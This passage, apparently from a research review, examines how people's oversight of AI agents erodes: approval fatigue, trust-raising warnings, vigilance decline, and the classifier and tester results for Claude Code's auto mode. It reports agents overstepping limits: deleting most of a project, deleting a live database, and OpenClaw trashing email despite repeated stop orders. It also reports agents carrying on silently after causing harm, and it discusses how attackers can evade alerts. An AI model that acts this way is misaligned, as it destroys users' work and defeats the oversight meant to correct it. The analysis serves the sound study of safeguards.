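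The case for accepting the risk is stronger when the approval prompts are uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. If the user cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, reading carefully helps little. But someone who turns off every prompt also loses the clear ones, such as a request to delete a folder they recognize.

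A single setting also covers actions the user has not thought about. One person turned off deletion protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had accepted the risk of a few wrong deletions, but probably never considered the risk of losing most of the project.

This makes it hard to say how many of the 80 reports are cases of utility override. The label means that the user had automatic approval on, but a public report may not include what they knew when they turned it on. Some users had presumably weighed the danger, while others may have turned it on to stop the prompts without thinking about the danger.

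### Losses that are rare, permanent or someone else's

The checking rule still holds when losses are rare and very large, but users are unlikely to learn it from experience. Suppose one task in 10,000 causes a fault that destroys 400 hours of work. A one-minute check that catches half of these faults saves 1.2 minutes on average, so it is worth making. Yet a user who never checks has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without such a loss. Most users would conclude that the check is a waste of time, and the few who learned otherwise would do so only after losing the work.

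Averages can also mislead when the loss is too big to absorb. Herley argued that users sensibly care about average harm rather than the worst case. That reasoning holds for a loss of ten hours, but a small company that loses its customer records may go out of business, even if the agent saved it time on other tasks. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

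Whether the user can undo an action matters as much as what the action is. If they can undo it, they may reasonably let the agent proceed and check afterwards. In the file-damage reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was reversible, it was easy to reverse in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29% and was partly or wholly permanent in 40%.

The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied consider whether an agent's mistakes can be undone. One relies on backups and Git, which records earlier versions of a project, to recover from mistakes. In the accompanying survey, 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) seem to reason similarly. They withdrew trust from an agent mainly when its action was irreversible and visible to other people, and high stakes alone mattered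 less.

But people can overestimate what they'll be able to undo. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git records only selected files within a project and stores the history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. In 42% of the incidents and attacks whose extent they could determine, the damage reached beyond the project. A sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, limits the damage but does not protect the files inside it.

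Even reading a file can have irreversible consequences, because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it to an attacker. Almost all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, though 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. However, users can't tell from a request to build a program which files the build will read.

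The person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one harmed by the agent's mistake. If a recruiter's agent emails an applicant's medical details to the wrong address, the applicant bears most of the harm. Herley similarly argued that a customer whose bank covers their losses gains little money by being careful. He also found that the time users would spend on phishing advice was worth more than all the losses it could prevent, no matter who bore them. That result depended on phishing losses being small, and it may not hold for an agent with access to other people's records.

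Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of agent action in the survey, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. Their employers may have had other protections, such as isolated test systems, so this doesn't prove that they exposed anyone to more danger. It does suggest that high stakes for other people are not enough to make developers read an agent's requests.

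Timing also encourages users to skip the check, because they save a minute immediately and with certainty, whereas the loss may come much later or never. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm at once. This probably overstates how quickly people notice, because someone who never discovers a leak cannot report it. The agent often doesn't help either. In 68% of the cases where the researchers knew how it had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

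### Approving under pressure

Developers described these trade-offs in interviews that Salerno and colleagues held between June and August 2026. One described having three hours to deliver something: "I'm not going to read anything." They would let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. A third felt that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to make them faster.

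Time is more valuable close to a deadline, so in that sense it is reasonable for a developer to spend less of it reading and checking. But the deadline does not reduce the chance of a fault or the damage a fault would do, and the developer's final test will catch only the problems it covers.

In the survey that followed the interviews, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, while 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer the agent to ask each time. Some interviewees approved most things in advance but kept credentials or certain commands off-limits. This fits the checking rule well because it saves their attention for the requests that could do the most harm.

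Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If someone clicks "Allow" 20 times on the afternoon of a deadline, an agent that learns from earlier choices might wrongly treat the clicks as a lasting preference and stop asking. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not watch anyone approve requests, so they can't say how many approvals had each cause.

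Wu and colleagues measured approval habits in a larger sample. In August and September 2026, they recruited developers through social media, referrals and Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after strict screening for careless and fake answers. They asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, and 64% did so that often for at least one type.

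The researchers acknowledge that this can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions, and they treat it as a habit, not an error. It is harder to defend for the one in five who often let an agent read secrets without looking closely.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Code review cannot replace the review of actions, because a leaked password or a deleted file outside the project may leave no trace in the code. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

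Developers who knew about earlier trouble with agents were no more cautious than those who didn't. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

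These answers don't establish that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The comparison group is small, and the survey can't show whether people heard about the incidents before or after they formed their habits. When the researchers separately analyzed the participants recruited through social media and referrals, some estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers skip the prompts because nobody has told them what can go wrong.

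Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention from approving actions to watching the agent work. In the survey, 57% said they monitor its output and intervene when necessary. Monitoring can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but a deletion or a leak may finish before anyone can react.

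## Warnings that increase trust

A warning can make a risk seem smaller when the user takes it as a sign that the system is trustworthy. This effect is called transparency preference.

A warning can increase trust because it conveys both that harm is possible and that somebody is watching for it. If an agent interrupts a booking to flag a strange price, the user may reasonably check that price, but may also assume that the agent would have flagged any other strange price.

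The wording can add to this impression. An experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used a disclaimer that told people to verify the advice because "I may not have complete information about your context", which a conscientious human adviser might also say.

### More trust after missing the fault

Li and colleagues report that HAT-Lab participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the manipulation often said they trusted AI more afterwards. One of them, an IT professional, said the alert had made them more aware of threats and "improved my overall sense of safety". Another participant said alerts and transparency features "improved my confidence in these tools when properly monitored". A third praised the system for highlighting "even subtle issues" and concluded that "thoughtful safeguards are in place".

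These remarks are consistent with a preference for transparency, but the trust question measures that preference only weakly. After all the tasks, participants answered a single question: "how has your trust in AI systems changed?" The question was about AI systems in general, not the agents they had used, and they had to judge the change from memory.

They had probably also learned about some of the tampering by then, since the cover letter questionnaire disclosed it. Some may have trusted the system more because the researchers had told them about the fault. The remark about "subtle issues" could refer to that disclosure.

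Trust could also have risen without any warning. Participants who noticed nothing had just seen an agent complete three tasks, apparently without trouble. Comparing them with people who saw only the static disclaimer doesn't fully solve this problem. More people noticed a fault when shown the alert, so those who still missed the fault may have been more trusting to begin with.

Even if the warnings increased trust, people did not necessarily check less. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice about what to do. A user who is glad to see alerts may read them carefully and check as much as before. One HAT-Lab questionnaire included a question about how many cover letters participants had reviewed in detail, but Li and colleagues do not report whether people whose trust rose had reviewed fewer.

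### Disclaimers that lower trust

Trust can also fall without much change in what people conclude. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

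- The chatbot is an AI, not a human.
- It may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong.
- It may do this, and doing so has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. But participants who saw these warnings were about as sure they were in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as those who saw no label.

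The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect of interest was 0.15 standard deviations. The warnings about flattery reduced how right people felt by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09, but the 95% intervals extended to about 0.20. The warnings may therefore have reduced the chatbot's influence about as much as they reduced trust.

This experiment is good evidence that warnings do not always raise trust. However, the banners named a flaw without implying that anyone was checking for it. HAT-Lab's alert appeared when output looked suspicious, so users had more reason to believe that something was monitoring the agent.

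Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found a reaction closer to the HAT-Lab remarks. In this exploratory survey, 52 people rated short passages of advice with different disclaimers or none. One respondent said a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold type, but they also rated it at 3.12 when they had seen no disclaimer, so these ratings probably don't measure its effect very well.

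### Stated uncertainty and explanations

Either high or low stated confidence can reassure people. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. One interpreted a low-confidence label as the makers saying "we want to let you at least know we're trying". Another said that if the AI was very confident, they would assume it had already verified the answer and that they did not need to.

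In a larger experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Signs of confidence affected their ratings only slightly. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount, even though one incorrect answer gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

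The researchers varied stated confidence independently of whether the answer was correct, so stated confidence could not help anyone spot the wrong answers. The comparison also left out people who saw no sign of confidence, so it cannot show whether admitting doubt makes an answer more believable than leaving the doubt out.

Other findings on stated uncertainty are mixed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. If people reject right and wrong answers alike, they are more cautious but no better at finding faults.

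Explanations have clearer effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation with supporting details made people rely on an answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the answer came with sources.

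Users can learn something about a particular answer from an inconsistency, but not from a general disclaimer. They can also learn from sources if they can tell whether the sources support the claim. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* refers to research in which citations increased trust even when their support for the claim was weak.

### What the absence of an alert is worth

Once a system shows alerts, users may assume that anything without an alert is safe. Misinformation researchers call a similar problem the implied truth effect, in which people judge unlabeled content to be more accurate than it is when other content carries a warning. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages. One participant thought readers might assume that everything without a highlight was fine.

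Silence from a working alert is some evidence that the output is sound. Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are faulty and that alerts appear on 60% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. These figures are invented, but they show how to work out what silence is worth. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| No alert | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

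The chance of a fault is 10% overall, about 57% (60/105) when there is an alert, and about 4.5% (40/895) when there is none. Users are therefore right to worry less when there is no alert, but its absence doesn't prove that an output is safe, since 40 of the 100 faulty outputs produce no alert.

Whether a 4.5% chance of a fault is low enough to skip a check depends on how much harm the fault would do. If each fault wastes 100 minutes and a one-minute check catches half of them, the threshold is 2%, as calculated earlier, so the user should still check the outputs without alerts. If a fault would waste only 10 minutes, the threshold would be 20%, and checking only the outputs with alerts would be sensible.

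The absence of an alert is weaker evidence that an output is sound when somebody is trying to deceive the user, because an attacker may be able to adjust the manipulation until it no longer triggers the alert. If alerts appeared on only 5% of tampered outputs, the same rate as for sound ones, the absence of an alert would give the user no evidence about tampering. Even if an alert catches ordinary mistakes, users can't infer that it will also catch attacks.

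Some tools show a message even when they detect no problem. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension they built that sends each exchange with a chatbot to another language model for review. The extension then displays a small label indicating either that the reviewing model detected issues or that it detected none. By default, the reviewing model comes from a different company than the chatbot.

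The message that there are no issues means only that the reviewer found none. The reviewer sees the latest exchange and some recent conversation, so it might catch a claim that sounds overconfident but not a false price that looks plausible. Users can also change the tool's sensitivity. At a low setting, the reviewer would probably miss more problems and still show the same reassuring message.

### When the AI's own reading reassures

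An AI can reassure people even without displaying a warning. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026), a paper from the information systems conference AMCIS, proposes an "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which people become less vigilant because they let an AI interpret a situation for them.

Suppose an assistant summarizes an email as a routine invoice from a supplier. The user pays the invoice after reading only the summary, but might have noticed an unfamiliar sender or bank account in the original email. The user asked the assistant to save reading time, yet treats the summary as though the assistant had also checked for fraud.

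In Abouzahra's model, the AI's interpretation acts as an authoritative "safety signal". People let the AI do the interpreting instead of checking for themselves, and they perceive less of a threat. Unlike algorithmic adherence, this does not depend on the AI performing well. A single interpretation could be enough, even from an AI the user has never tried.

The proposal is plausible, but the paper describes planned experiments and reports no results. The experiments would cover sorting messages, sharing sensitive data and using AI tools that an employer has not approved. Researchers would need to show that people check less because of the AI's interpretation. If they only compared people with and without a summary, they could mistake the time saved by reading less for a reduced sense of danger.

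### When more trust is justified

A good safeguard reduces risk, so users should trust a system more when it has one. If an alert reliably catches false prices, for example, users are right to worry less about prices. Li and colleagues describe the rise in trust as a danger in one part of their paper and as "earned trust" in another.

The study's evidence that the trust was earned is weak. Participants whose trust had increased were more willing to recommend HAT-Lab, though the difference was clear only in the static disclaimer group. The question was about recommending the experiment to raise awareness of AI safety, so a high rating does not mean that the safeguard worked. In the alert group, participants who noticed nothing, whom the alert had therefore failed to help, found the session more pleasant than those who noticed a fault (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5).

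Whether a warning justifies more trust also depends on its type. HAT-Lab's reminder appeared beside every response, so it is no reason to think a particular output is safer, although a company that adds such reminders may be more careful in other ways. An alert can be such a reason, depending on how many faults it catches and what users do when no alert appears.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, suppose that a user's own check catches half of all faults:

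| What the user checks | Number of checks | Faults caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Every output, without alerts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Only outputs with alerts | 105 | 30 |
| Only outputs with alerts, when each alert shows where to look and the check catches 90% | 105 | 54 |

Alerts help someone who previously checked nothing. But someone who used to check everything and now checks only when an alert appears catches 20 fewer faults, unless the alerts also make the checks more effective. This user catches more faults than before only if the alerts raise the success rate of those checks above 83% (0.50/0.60). Below that rate, the time saved may still be worth the additional missed faults if each one does little harm.

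An experiment could show whether the extra trust is justified. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without alerts, give both groups a mixture of sound and faulty outputs, and have the alerts miss some of the faults. They would then record trust, the checks people made, the time they spent and the faults they let through. The trust would be misplaced if people with alerts checked outputs without an alert less and let more serious faults through overall, but justified if they let fewer through or saved enough time to make up for a few minor ones.

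## How vigilance declines and the failures reinforce one another

People who use an agent every day tend to check its work less after three months than they did in the first week. This is vigilance degradation, and at least three processes can produce it. Users may stop noticing a prompt that always looks the same, which psychologists call habituation. They may learn from experience that the agent rarely fails. Or they may keep checking but miss a larger share of the faults because faults have become rare.

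| Process | What causes it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same prompt or warning many times | A break, or a prompt that looks different |
| Learning from success | Tasks that seem to have gone well | A failure that the user notices |
| Poorer detection of rare faults | Long runs of sound work | More frequent faults |

All three can affect the same person at once. Learning from success is partly reasonable, since a reliable agent needs less checking. Habituation is harder to justify because it happens whether or not the earlier prompts were harmless.

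### Getting used to a warning

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed habituation over time in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In one experiment, they showed people security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive working days while tracking their eyes. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. In another, people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller among people whose warnings kept changing appearance.

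That difference is good evidence of habituation. Both groups had the same chance to learn whether ignoring a warning led to harm, so learning from success can't easily explain why one group stayed more careful.

An agent's permission prompts can easily cause habituation because the box and its buttons stay the same and only the line describing the action changes. Someone who has stopped looking closely at the box may miss that line, which is the one part that matters. Habituation is only one cause of approval fatigue. People can also be tired of reading or in a hurry.

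### What a run of successes teaches

Suppose a user knows nothing about an agent at first and considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After n tasks without a failure, their estimate of the chance that the next task fails should be

1 / (n + 2)

This is a case of the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century.

| Successes in a row | Estimated chance that the next task fails |
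|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 18 | 5% |
| 48 | 2% |
| 98 | 1% |

In the earlier example, a one-minute check was worth making only if more than 2% of tasks had a fault. A user who followed the rule would stop checking after 49 successes, when the estimate falls to 1/51, just under 2%. They would stop because they had updated their estimate, not because they had become lazy or forgotten that agents fail.

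A failure that the user notices should have a lasting effect on their estimate of the risk. With one failure in n tasks, the estimate is 2/(n + 2), which takes 99 tasks in total to fall below 2%. Real users may relax much sooner. In the coding experiment described earlier, the extra care after a visible failure seemed to disappear after one success, though that comparison included very few people.

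Luck can also mislead the user. An agent that fails in 5% of tasks has about an 8% chance of completing 49 in a row without a failure (0.95⁴⁹). After such a run, its user would stop checking and so stop collecting the evidence that could correct their misplaced trust.

A more serious problem is that users count a fault they missed as a success. Suppose an agent fails in 4% of tasks. A user who catches every fault has a 14% chance of seeing none in the first 49 tasks. One who catches half has a 37% chance, so the less thorough user is more likely to conclude that checking is unnecessary.

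Good experiences with an AI assistant can be misleading. In HAT-Lab, a teacher who used to think that AI needed double or triple checking found the study's agent "just fine". The researchers had tampered with practically every task, so the teacher had probably missed the faults.

The rule also depends on the next task being like the previous ones. Forty-nine successful flight searches are little evidence that an agent will handle its first payment correctly, because a payment can go wrong in ways that a search cannot. Even a longer version of a familiar task may be much riskier. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, such an agent completes five steps without an error 77% of the time, but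 20 steps only 36% of the time. An update may also replace the agent's underlying model, in which case the user's past successes came partly from a different system.

Higher stakes require more evidence even when the kind of task stays the same. If a fault could destroy a week's work, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 2% to about 0.08%, and the user would need about 1,200 successes before it made sense to stop checking. Someone who stopped after 49 would be accepting an estimated risk more than 20 times the threshold. Users risk making this mistake if they form one general impression of the agent's reliability and apply it to every task.

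### Missing faults because they are rare

People who keep checking can still become worse at it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up the search sooner.

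Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggest that most of this low-prevalence effect comes from people becoming less willing to say that a target is present. Their ability to tell whether one is there, which d′ measures, stays about the same. An odd fare might therefore look as odd as ever to an agent's user, but the user needs more convincing before treating it as a fault.

Some misses are hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared in a simple search when people could correct their previous answer, although other researchers still found it in harder searches. People can go back to a spreadsheet they have reviewed, but they often can't reverse a deletion they have just approved.

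A more reliable agent is still safer overall, at least on these figures. In 1,000 outputs with a 10% fault rate, a person who misses 16% of faults lets 16 through. At a 1% fault rate, a person who misses 30% lets three through. Faults become ten times rarer, but missed faults become only about five times rarer because checking is weaker. These miss rates come from pictures of objects, and researchers would need to measure them again for text, code or permission prompts.

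### Permission prompts in a long session

The largest experiment on how people review an agent's permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval with the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 people, whom it describes as paid professional testers. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study, so none of their own projects were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated but didn't know on which behavior.

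Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no harm. The classifier then had to judge the same commands. Anthropic reports the two totals and the cases where tester and classifier disagreed, from which the other numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
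|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their review to the classifier would have helped very little in this test.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%. This looks like approval fatigue. The classifier's rate did not fall as sessions got longer, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognize. But people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

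But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, and 874 of them would still have approved one. Some may have become used to approving prompts during earlier coding work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed it could do no damage in a test environment.

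The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100% despite being useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorized. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work does not clearly authorize overwriting its history.

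Those 52 actions are a more realistic test than an obviously dangerous command, but the sample is small and includes actions that an employee had stopped. The same article says that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, but the experiment suggests that few people do.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most of its individual and team plans. According to the same page, business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so the company benefits if people stop approving actions by hand. A modest bias in the design could not explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%. Still, an independent experiment would be more convincing if it used people working on their own projects, who would have something to lose.

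The company also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless and fit the task. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, which suggests that they still do some reviewing. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, so the two rates aren't comparable measures of attention.

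Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a language model to grade what happened in each. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

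### What experienced users do instead

Users who stop approving each action may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

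Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. New users inspect each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If vigilance had simply faded, interruptions should have become rarer.

This is fair evidence against a general loss of interest, but it does not show that the new kind of supervision works as well as the old one. Many interruptions were about getting the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a harmful action and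 stop it.

The most experienced users may also have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. The data covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may not be typical. Claude Code asked before acting by default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval could come from people learning how to change a setting they had never liked.

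Users can reasonably supervise an agent somewhat less if it improves, because there is less to correct. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The company's two datasets together suggest that people who give up manual approval may lose less protection than expected, because most testers approved the dangerous command anyway. But nobody has measured how many dangerous actions experienced users catch by watching and interrupting, so although the rise from 5% to 9% shows that supervision has changed form, we can't tell whether it has become better or worse.

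### How one failure can lead to another

Li and colleagues argue that each failure mode leads to the next, which they call the "cognitive escalation effect". The user first finds the agent so useful that they overlook its risks. As the work continues to look good, they check less of it and trust the agent more. Eventually, they leave the judgment to the agent. In the terms used here, utility override leads to partial verification and then to algorithmic adherence.

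Li and colleagues support this sequence with remarks from participants, such as one who had noticed how many kinds of task they could do in a short time. These remarks show that people held such views at the end of a session, but not that anyone moved from one view to the next. The researchers acknowledge that their single-session study is a snapshot and that research on declining vigilance would have to follow people for weeks or months.

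Other sequences would fit the same remarks. A developer with a deadline might check very little from the first day, therefore find no faults, and only then decide that the agent is reliable. An employee might defer to an agent because their employer recommended it, and discover later how useful it is. Researchers would have to measure the same people's checking and trust repeatedly, and see which changes first, to find out which sequence is typical. They could also randomly vary one factor, for instance by giving some users an agent that makes more visible mistakes, and measure how much the others change.

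Some of these failures plausibly reinforce one another, whichever comes first. An incomplete check misses faults, and the user counts the faulty work as a success, so further checking seems less worthwhile. Familiarity can also hide the results of earlier neglect, because a user who has stopped reading prompts won't see the one that would have made them more careful.

Lost skill could add to this. Mitchell and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. A developer who no longer writes code may gradually get worse at reviewing it.

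A less skilled reviewer also has less reason to check. Suppose a user's one-minute check used to catch half of all faults and now catches a quarter. The failure rate needed to justify the check doubles from 2% to 4%, and under the rule of succession the user would stop checking after 24 successes instead of 49. Each step is sensible given the one before, but the user ends up less protected and less able to regain that protection.

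Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a loop that involves the agent. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, so poor oversight could affect what the models learn. For example, if users approve actions they haven't read, a developer who treated those approvals as signs of good work would train the agent to repeat those actions. This mechanism is possible, but the approval figures above don't show that it has happened.

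### Weeks of success in a test inbox

Summer Yue, the researcher mentioned earlier whose agent kept deleting her email, works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her case is unusually well documented because she published screenshots and explained what she thought had gone wrong. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email and run commands on its user's computer.

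Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes the screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked in what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its earlier conversation to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction to wait.

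The agent then began to move messages to the trash in bulk. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01, she told it not to do that. She told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying the same. The headline of the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry describes only a reported attempt to delete her emails. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes a later message in which the agent said it had trashed or archived "hundreds" of emails. An agent's report about itself is poor evidence, but "hundreds"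 fits the screenshots better than no loss at all. All these accounts depend largely on what Yue posted.

Yue attributed her mistake to her earlier success with the agent. Landymore quotes her reply to another programmer: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks." She also wrote that the agent had gained her trust. She made the mistake before the deletions began, when she decided that the agent was ready for her real inbox. Once they began, she was still vigilant enough to notice the problem and try to stop it within minutes.

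Suppose she had tested the agent once a day for three weeks. After 21 successes, the rule of succession gives an estimated failure rate of about 4% for another run in the toy inbox. If the small inbox never triggered compaction, an agent that would lose her instruction during compaction would have behaved the same there as one that would keep it. She therefore couldn't have learned from any number of successful tests whether her agent had this fault.

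A wrong deletion was also more serious in the real inbox, which contained messages Yue needed, than in the toy inbox, where it would have done almost no harm. Yue explained her mistake afterwards, and people can be wrong about why they did something. But her explanation fits the recorded sequence of events, and she had no obvious reason to invent a mistake that embarrassed her.

### From one user to an organization

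An organization can learn the wrong lesson from success even when its members follow the rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people become so used to a departure from a standard that they no longer see it as a departure.

The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, that hot gas was not supposed to damage. Engineers found damage after an early flight, analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights came back safely despite more damage, which seemed to confirm that judgment. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching because of the cold, but their evidence did not persuade the managers. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees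 colder than at any previous launch. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned before Challenger's last flight. By the rule of succession, that record implies a risk of about 4% for the next mission, which is already high for a flight with people on board. But none of those missions had tested the seals in such cold, just as Yue's trial on a toy inbox had not tested compaction.

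This differs from utility override because, in Vaughan's account, NASA's staff had come to see the damage as normal and did not think they were taking an unacceptable risk.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied her idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies increasingly let language models take consequential actions, although the models don't reliably follow instructions and attackers can manipulate them. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies relax their precautions or remove human oversight. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security.

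Rehberger argues by analogy and does not measure how often this happens. The analogy is strongest for attacks, because an attacker may not have tried yet or may wait until the agent has access to something valuable. It is weaker for ordinary mistakes, where a long record of similar tasks does provide evidence of how reliable the agent is. NASA also had formal reviews that recorded each sign of damage, while a company whose staff approve prompts without reading them may have no record of how often its agents nearly did harm.

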